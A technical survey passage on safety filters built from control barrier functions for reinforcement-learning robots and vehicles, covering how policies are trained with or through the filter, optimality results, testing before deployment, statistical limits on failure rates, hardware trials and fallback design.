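The usual fix is to subtract w‖u_p − u‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. With w = 1, the car's penalty is 5.4 for proposing +2 and 1.8 for proposing +1, so the critic's value estimate now increases as proposals get closer to the permitted actions.

In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return. The filter leaves permitted actions unchanged, so a policy that proposes the best safe actions incurs no penalty. During training, however, most policies add random noise to explore. If the car's proposals average exactly the limit of −0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of them exceed the limit, and the average penalty is 0.125w per step. The policy can reduce this penalty by staying further from the limit, so a large w makes it more cautious than safety requires.

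A penalty in the reward does not restore the lost gradient when the filter is part of the policy, because the critic's gradient still passes through the filter's Jacobian. Engineers instead add the squared correction to the policy's loss. This pulls an unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted set but no further, and it does not account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposal. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter, so it can move proposals well inside the permitted set.

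The second critic worked better for the pendulum, the drone and the energy system, while the simpler loss worked better for the robot among obstacles, whose best actions usually lie on the edge of the permitted set. On each task, at least one of these repairs did at least as well as penalising corrections with the filter in the environment, but training took 3–12 times as much computation. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and finding that weight would take an engineer further computation.

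### A differentiable robust filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) argued for differentiating through the filter. Cheng and colleagues had guided exploration with a separate network trained to imitate earlier corrections. Errors in that network can mislead the policy, and the learning algorithm still treated the filter as part of the environment. Emam and colleagues instead put the filter's quadratic program into the training loss of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The critic learns the value of the executed action, and the gradient passes through the program's optimality conditions.

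Their filter, like that of Cheng and colleagues, takes its margin for disturbances from a Gaussian process. If the reward function and the safety constraints are known in advance, the algorithm also uses this model to simulate short runs as extra training data. The runs are short because model errors accumulate. Each training update solves a batch of quadratic programs, but the deployed filter solves only one per step. Its guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the estimated range and the program needs no slack.

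Emam and colleagues argue that corrections can change sharply near unsafe states, which makes them hard to learn as part of an unknown environment. The later TD3 results suggest that losing part of the gradient can be the bigger problem. But that comparison did not include SAC, so it doesn't establish which problem is bigger for their method.

### What a drone learned from training with the filter

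Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues modified PPO by filtering every training action, penalising the squared correction, and starting each episode from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. The table compares this method with ordinary training, with and without a fixed penalty for each violation.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
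|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter improved the final return by less than 4 points over the best violation penalty, a small gain compared with the spread of about 14 across training seeds and starting states. The filter made a much bigger difference during training, when it almost eliminated violations. Those that remained came from slack in its constraints. The drone also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than with ordinary training, although each step took about five times as long to compute. The extra computation is worthwhile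 on a real machine, where each step takes time and each crash costs money.

The policies trained with small correction weights could not fly without the filter. The policy trained with a weight of 10 earned the same return with or without the filter, but every policy in the study violated the limits when the filter was off.

Policies trained in simulation flew a real Crazyflie through a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, a task with a maximum return of 375. The return was 263.5 with ordinary training, 311.7 with a violation penalty, and 316.1 when the policy was trained with the filter. On this simpler task, the penalty alone gave most of the improvement that training with the filter did.

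### Training with the filter and then removing it

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for robots that cannot rely on a filter at deployment. A humanoid has little computing time to spare, and noise in its estimated state makes the barrier condition unreliable. CBF-RL therefore uses the filter only in simulation and trains the policy to propose safe actions by itself.

The algorithm is PPO, with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel. The filter uses the closed-form correction. With α(h) = ah and a time step Δt, it preserves at least a fraction 1 − aΔt of the margin at each step, apart from an error that vanishes as Δt shrinks. At every step the policy also receives the safety reward

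min(r, 0) + exp(−‖u_p − u‖²/σ²) − 1

where r is the value of the barrier condition at the proposal and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the correction. The first term penalises a proposal in proportion to how far it falls short of the condition. The remaining terms penalise the correction itself, but never by more than 1, so a huge correction cannot swamp the rest of the reward. A safe proposal loses nothing.

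To separate the filter's effect from the reward's, researchers trained four policies to steer a point robot to a goal among obstacles, then tested each one in 1,000 random environments.

| Trained with | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

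The policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without a filter when both were run unfiltered. Action aliasing may explain this, because the filter had removed the consequences of driving at an obstacle, so nothing in training discouraged it. Yun, Li and Azizan's drone had the same weakness and broke through its ceiling in every episode once they removed the filter.

Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the reward. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded only 0.8 percentage points more often than the one trained with the reward alone, a difference that could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The difference was clearer when random disturbances, scaled to 20 per cent of the top speed, acted on the robot. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of environments, against 87.6 per cent for the reward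 alone. The filter also sped up learning and prevented violations during training.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter or further training. The policy sends position targets to 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier uses the simplified point model, with h as the clearance from the nearest obstacle. A camera located the obstacles, which were modelled as cylinders. When the operator's command would have driven the robot into one, it changed its velocity and walked round the obstacle.

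For stairs, h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the riser of the stair after the one it is stepping onto, so the barrier discourages the robot from stubbing its toe. The deployed policy could not see the stairs and sensed them through its joints and body motion, so a runtime filter could not have used this barrier, which requires the riser's position. During training, the simulator supplied that position, and the critic also received a height map. The robot climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and rougher concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed up and down stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled.

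These trials show that a policy can carry over safe behaviour to hardware, but they do not measure how often it fails. Removing the filter replaces a guarantee with a measured success rate. The policy failed in 73 of the 1,000 test environments, and its 92.7 per cent success rate applies to environments generated in the same way. A different layout or a faster robot could change that rate, and without the filter no barrier condition would stop an unsafe command.

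### Whether filtering has to cost performance

A common objection to filters is that they limit what a policy can achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved in October 2025 that a perfect filter does not. A perfect filter passes every action that keeps the machine in its largest control-invariant set within the constraint set, and replaces every other action with one that does. The theorem also assumes that

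- every episode starts in that set
- the filter, the dynamics and the reward function do not change over time
- rewards are bounded and later ones count less
- the same filter stays on at deployment.

Training with the filter is safe whatever the policy proposes, because every executed action keeps the machine in the safe set. An algorithm that converges on all problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges with the filter, because the machine and filter together form another such problem.

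The optimality claim follows from two comparisons. A policy that is already safe proposes only actions that the filter passes, so it earns the same return with the filter as without it. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return. Any policy combined with the filter executes only safe actions, so the combination is a safe policy and cannot earn more than the best safe return. The two returns are therefore equal, and a policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return.

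The CBF-QP is usually not a perfect filter in this sense. At 10 m and 6 m/s, the car could accelerate at +2 for a tenth of a second and still have 4.6 m left after an emergency stop, but the filter with α(h) = h makes it brake. Under this barrier condition, the car's margin takes at least 4.0 seconds to fall from 5.5 m to 0.1 m. A perfect filter would let the car lose the same margin in 0.4 seconds at full acceleration. Training cannot recover this difference. The two comparisons still apply, but only to policies that satisfy the barrier condition, so the filtered policy can at best match the best of those. Updating the filter's learned model during training also breaks the assumption that the filter does not change.

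Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard safe-RL problems. Their filters override unsafe actions using a learned fallback policy, so they only approximate a perfect filter. One filter, which works like model-predictive shielding, had no violations in five training runs per task. Another, which relied only on learned safety values, allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. The filtered policies matched or exceeded the final return of ordinary SAC. In the task that rewarded fast laps of a circle between walls, the shielding filter also made learning much faster.

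The SAC baseline ended each episode at the first violation, so it too had to learn to avoid the walls. The experiments therefore show that filtering was no worse than learning safety by trial and error, which is the relevant comparison if violations are unacceptable. The objection still holds for overcautious filters and for policies trained without one. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast a policy learns, so it doesn't rule out the stalled training runs that action aliasing can cause.

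### Choosing the correction by long-term value

An engineer who cannot retrain the policy can change how the filter measures "nearest". The CBF-QP treats a change of one unit in any direction as equally costly, though some changes reduce later reward much more than others. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, weight the distance by the curvature of the critic's estimate Q at the proposed action. The filter minimises

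(u − u_p)ᵀW(u − u_p), with W = −∇²Q

where ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the action. W is large in directions where Q falls steeply as the action moves away from the proposal.

Suppose a wall runs diagonally across a robot's path, so that its forward and sideways velocities may add up to at most 1 m/s. The policy proposes 1 m/s in each direction, and forward errors cost nine times as much as sideways ones:

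Q = −½[9(u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)²]

The ordinary filter returns 0.5 m/s in each direction, which lowers Q by 1.25. The weighted filter returns 0.9 m/s forwards and 0.1 m/s sideways, which lowers Q by only 0.45. The two actions are equally safe because the weighting changes only the objective, not the constraint.

If Q is quadratic in the action and peaks at the proposal, the weighted filter finds the safe action with the highest Q. Otherwise, Lin and Xu bound the shortfall in Q by L₂D³/(3μ³), where L₂ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes, D is an upper bound on the weighted size of the correction, and μ² is the smallest curvature. The bound is tight for small corrections but loosens quickly as they grow.

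Q must be learned without the filter, because a critic that treats the filter as part of the environment is flat for unsafe proposals and has no curvature to use there. But Q then estimates the return when the machine can take any action from the next step on. If the filter has to correct many steps in a row, the actual return may be lower than Q predicts.

A simulated quadrotor flying around obstacles tracked the reference path more closely with the weighted filter than with the ordinary one, and the two filters took about the same time to solve. The controller was a learning-based planner, not an RL policy, and the barrier constraints included slack.

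### Tuning the policy and the filter together

The weighting can also help with stalling, because it changes the direction in which the filter pushes the machine. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues treated the nominal controller's gains, the filter's distance weighting and the constant in α(h) = ah as one set of parameters. Their algorithm simulates the filtered system from many starting states, measures how far it stays from the goal, and differentiates that distance with respect to all the parameters. The filter's parameters affect the correction directly, so they still receive a gradient when the filter overrides the controller.

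The method applies to linear systems with linear controllers. Every update keeps the unfiltered controller stable, so an engineer can stop training at any point and still have a stable controller. The algorithm merges the obstacles into one smooth barrier and uses the closed-form correction to avoid differentiating through an optimization problem with many constraints.

They tested it on a point robot whose action is its velocity. In a walled area with five elliptical obstacles, the original controller and filter created three stable stall points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable stall points remained, and the robot reached its goal safely from every starting state they sampled.

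## Testing a filtered policy before deployment

A filtered policy that reaches its goal safely from every sampled state in simulation can still fail on a real machine. Engineers can run the cheapest tests first and the most dangerous last, so that they find most faults before anything can break.

### Checking the proof against the machine

The engineer first checks that the barrier's proof covers the whole certified set, that this set lies inside the constraint set, and that the proof uses the same input limits and control period as the deployed filter. The engineer then measures the quantities in the remaining assumptions, such as braking strength, delay or the largest error in the estimated state.

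Even a basic measurement, such as the robot's mass, can reveal a large error in its model. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, found that their Unitree H1 humanoid's mass differed from the official model by more than 8 kg, over 10 per cent of its weight.

Some assumptions behind a safety guarantee cannot hold on the real machine. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, filters a robot arm's motion near an object it must not touch. The filter's guarantee assumes a fixed object, exact geometry and continuous control. In use, the object moves, a camera estimates its shape, and the filter holds each command for 50 ms. Agarwal therefore presents the drop in collisions as an experimental result, without a guarantee.

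### Searching near h = 0

Like the sampled checks of a neural barrier, these tests should concentrate on the edge of the certified set. If the example car's starting gaps and speeds were chosen at random, up to 100 m and 6 m/s, only about 1 in 1,000 tests would start with h below 0.1 m. It is better to choose a speed, calculate the stopping distance and start the car with a gap 0.1 m longer.

At each such state, the engineer checks that some allowed action meets the barrier condition, then runs the learned policy, followed by a deliberately bad one that always accelerates towards the wall. An optimiser can adjust the starting state to lower the minimum value of h reached during the run.

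Testing should include a separate search for states where several constraints are tight at once, because conflicts appear there. In simulated tests of the H1, Muraccioli and colleagues saw no infeasible programs on flat ground, even at high commanded walking speeds. On uneven ground, infeasibility rates were about 5 per cent for one version of their filter and 11 per cent for another.

### Replaying runs under altered conditions

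The next step is to repeat the hardest runs with a different mass, friction, delay and sensor noise. Changing one quantity at a time shows which error the filter tolerates least, but errors it tolerates separately can cause a crash together. Suppose the car starts braking 6 m from the wall at 6 m/s. With brakes at three quarters of their strength, it stops just in time. With full-strength brakes and a delay of 0.1 s, it stops with 0.9 m to spare. With both faults, it hits the wall at 1.9 m/s.

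These sweeps can also show how accurate the sensors must be and how often they must update. In simulation, Agarwal found that the filter kept 92 per cent of its reduction in collisions when the object's estimated position was off by 25 mm, and 73 per cent when it was off by 50 mm. In a separate test with an object moving at 50 mm/s, updating its position once a second worked about as well as updating it 20 times a second. With an update every two seconds, the collision rate rose to 28 per cent, close to the 30 per cent without any updates.

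Recordings from hardware make replays more realistic. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) tested a barrier filter on a heavy truck following a vehicle that brakes hard. The filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to keep it on the real truck, whose acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers added the recorded difference to the simulation, the simulated truck failed as well. A filter with an input-to-state safety margin then passed the same simulation.

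### Moving to hardware

Early hardware tests can use an obstacle that exists only in software. The truck's controller responded to a recording of a braking vehicle, which also made the runs repeatable. For a drone, the boundary can be a virtual line in open air with free space beyond it.

Low speed limits the damage from a failure, but it also reduces the effects of the faults that the test should expose. Halving the speed halves the stopping distance added by a delay and quarters the distance added by weak brakes. If the car starts braking at the edge of its certified set, a 0.1 s delay adds 0.6 m at 6 m/s and 0.3 m at 3 m/s. Brakes at three quarters of their strength add 1.5 m at 6 m/s but less than 0.4 m at 3 m/s.

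Engineers can test the filtered policy at several low speeds to identify which fault is present and predict its effect at full speed. They should raise the speed only while the lowest measured h agrees with the prediction.

### What to log

| Record | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest h | Below zero although the program was feasible | Error in the model, the measured state or the timing |
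| Frequency of corrections | The filter corrects most actions | Overcautious barrier, or a policy that keeps pushing against it |
| Size of corrections | Rare but very large | Rate function α that lets the filter act too late |
| Infeasible steps | Any inside the certified set | Conflicting constraints, or a barrier that ignores an input limit |
| Longest solve time | Close to the control period | Commands that arrive late |
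| Task success | Lower with the filter than without it | Stall points, or states missing from the policy's training |

The lowest h should come from an independent measurement where possible, because the filter's own value includes its sensing errors. In six of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal's system identified the wrong object as the hazard and avoided that one instead. The logged h could then stay positive while the arm hit the real hazard. Recording a separate h for each part of the machine also helps locate a problem. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) record it for every link of a robot arm.

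A filter's corrections are most informative when engineers compare those on hardware with those in simulation. One version of Muraccioli and colleagues' filter stays as close as possible to the policy's joint torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques should produce. Between simulation and the real H1 robot, the average torque correction rose only from 2.1 to 2.6 N·m in the torque version, but from 7.4 to 12.4 N·m in the acceleration version, which depends more on the mass model.

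Timing logs should cover the whole control cycle. Agarwal's filter took at most 2.2 ms in 99 per cent of steps, well within its 50 ms period. But the policy took 177 ms to compute each batch of ten actions, long enough to stall the loop if the robot waits for it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

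p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no violation in 10,000 runs, the violation rate is below about 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A single violation would raise this upper limit to about 0.047 per cent. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would have about two violations a week.

Hardware studies are usually far smaller. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested filtered vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Each setting had 20 filtered runs with no collisions, which only puts the collision rate for that setting below about 14 per cent. Pooling the 240 filtered runs of the main experiment lowers the limit to about 1.2 per cent, but only for the average over that mix of tasks and policies.

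The runs must also be independent. A filter running at 400 Hz takes 10,000 steps in 25 seconds, but those steps belong to one run. Agarwal's simulated tests have 624 episodes per condition but only 13 scenes. Episodes in the same scene tend to have similar results, so Agarwal averages the results within each scene before testing for differences between methods.

The limit that a test puts on the crash rate applies only to the conditions it sampled. Ten thousand runs with good brakes give no limit on the crash rate with worn ones, and retraining the policy can change which states the machine visits. A proof covers every policy and every certified state, including states that no test has reached, but it holds only if the machine behaves as the model assumes.

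Testing the proof's assumptions can be more efficient than testing the whole machine. If the engineer measures braking strength under many loads and temperatures, those tests don't have to be repeated at every gap and speed, because the proof covers them.

### What the hardware trials covered

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) showed that a 10-gram microcontroller could run a filter at racing speed. Their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup controller that stops the drone and moves it away from the boundary. The table compares this work with the truck tests and four studies from 2026.

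| Trial | Model in the filter | Rate | Runs and failures | Not tested on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues, racing drone | Rigid body plus the flight controller's response | 400 Hz | Six flights, no violation | Learned policy, obstacles inside the fence |
| *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, truck | Acceleration equals the command, plus a bounded disturbance | – | 27 runs with the robust filter, h below zero in four of nine settings | Learned policy, automatic steering, other braking patterns |
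| Muraccioli and colleagues, Kinova arm | Full rigid-body dynamics plus an estimated disturbance | 1,000 Hz | Ten cycles and one test from an unfamiliar pose, no violation | Moving obstacles |
| Muraccioli and colleagues, H1 humanoid | Same | 400 Hz | About a minute per version, 0.80 or 1.32 violations a second | Fast walking, uneven ground, fallbacks |
| Agarwal, SO-101 arm with a VLA | Link motion predicted from the gripper command | 20 Hz | 16 episodes, contact in three | Protection of the elbow and upper arm |
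| Wilkinson and colleagues, Franka FR3 arm with a VLA | Joints move at the commanded velocity | 150 Hz | Demonstrations without failure counts | How often the system fails |
| Huang and colleagues, Franka Panda arm with two VLAs | Gripper and obstacle as ellipsoids | Policy at 15 Hz | 20 runs per setting, no collision | Moving obstacles, protection of the rest of the arm |

The pilot flew the drone at 104 km/h towards a virtual fence. The drone began to brake 15 m away and came no closer than 1.7 m, although the pilot kept trying to cross. A similar simulated run at 107 km/h had ended 0.12 m from the fence. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed, and the filter halted the drone's fall 1.8 m above the ground. In each of four further flights, the drone engaged the fence two to four times.

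In the truck tests, the theoretical and measured margins differed widely. With a constant κ of 4 in the input-to-state safety condition, the theorem guaranteed only that h would stay above −202.5 m, while the lowest measured value was 1.0 m. When κ instead grew with h, from 0.8 at the boundary, the truck behaved nearly the same on the road, but the guaranteed lower bound rose to about −7 m. With the most cautious setting, h never fell below 22 m, but the truck followed 25 m further back than intended at 16 m/s. Each setting was tested in only three runs, all using the same recording of a braking vehicle.

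In *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, Alan, He and colleagues (2022) tested a similar truck on a test track and a public highway, and reported no safety violation. Their scheme applies the lower of two accelerations, one from an energy-saving controller and one from a safety controller. They chose a safety controller that earlier road tests had supported instead of deriving one from a barrier, so the result is partly evidence for that controller.

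The H1 results show why a total can mislead. Violations fell from 10.04 a second without the filter to 0.80 with the torque version, but most of that drop came from torque limits, where violations fell from 8.97 a second to zero. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 a second, and rose to 1.32 with the acceleration version. Neither version had any violations in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues think that lag in the disturbance estimate when a foot hits the ground probably contributed to the violations on the real robot. One minute of walking per version is too little to rank the two.

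The trials with VLA models show that a filter can reduce task success. Without a filter, one of Huang and colleagues' policies put a sponge into a basket in 30 per cent of runs, but hit the obstacle every time. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but completed the task in only 5 per cent of runs, because the corrections moved the arm into positions that its training had not covered. Adding demonstrations along varied paths, instead of more of the usual ones, raised safe success to 65 per cent, and demonstrations of ways around an obstacle raised it to 75 per cent. The filter was still necessary, because without it the first of these retrained policies avoided collisions in only 80 per cent of runs and the second in 65 per cent.

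In Agarwal's test, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. The filter clearly reduced contact, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the contact rate with the filter is about 42 per cent. The arm completed 13 tasks without the filter and 11 with it.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter protects the whole arm and any object it holds. In simulation, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. On hardware, the arm twice placed a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and the barrier function h stayed positive on every link. Because h was computed from the robot's own cameras and laser scanners, it could not reveal contact with an object those sensors missed. Very fast obstacles can also move too quickly for the map to keep up, or require more joint speed than the arm has.

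### What happens when the filter fails

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, lists fresh state estimates, feasible corrections and a fallback for failed optimisation among a safety filter's requirements. Applying the policy's own action is a poor fallback, because it removes protection when the filter cannot find a safe correction. Agarwal's prototype does this when its optimisation problem is infeasible, and a safer fallback is left to future work.

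Muraccioli and colleagues simulated two fallbacks for the H1 on uneven ground. One damps joint motion, and the other returns to the policy with only its torques limited. The choice made no measurable difference to how long the robot kept going, and many runs still ended in a fall. A backup policy has a stronger basis as a fallback if the engineer has already checked that it returns the system safely. The drone's filter gives full control to such a policy as h reaches zero, without a solver.

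The filter can trigger the fallback itself when its optimization problem is infeasible, but not when its software has frozen. A separate watchdog, preferably on its own processor, should check that a new command arrives in every control period. It starts the fallback if the command is late or the state estimate is too old. A person with an emergency button is a useful extra safeguard but reacts too slowly to replace the watchdog. If the person takes one second to react, a car at 6 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

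The certified set must leave room for this switch. If the car's filter freezes at 6 m/s with an acceleration of +2 m/s² still applied, h falls by 0.9 m during the 0.1 s a watchdog takes to react. Full braking can then stop the car in time only if h was at least 0.9 m when the filter froze.

Stopping is the right fallback for the car approaching a wall, but a truck that stops on a highway may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a certified chain from a light curtain and emergency button to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The standard last link in such a chain cuts the motor power, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright and would fall. The robot's fallback has to be a controller that keeps it balanced until it can sit or kneel, but the G1's onboard computer is not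 safety-rated. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft standard under review for industrial robots that balance actively.

Engineers should test the fallback by causing failures on purpose. They can halt the filter's software, freeze a sensor reading or impose constraints that no action can meet, first in simulation and then on hardware at low speed.
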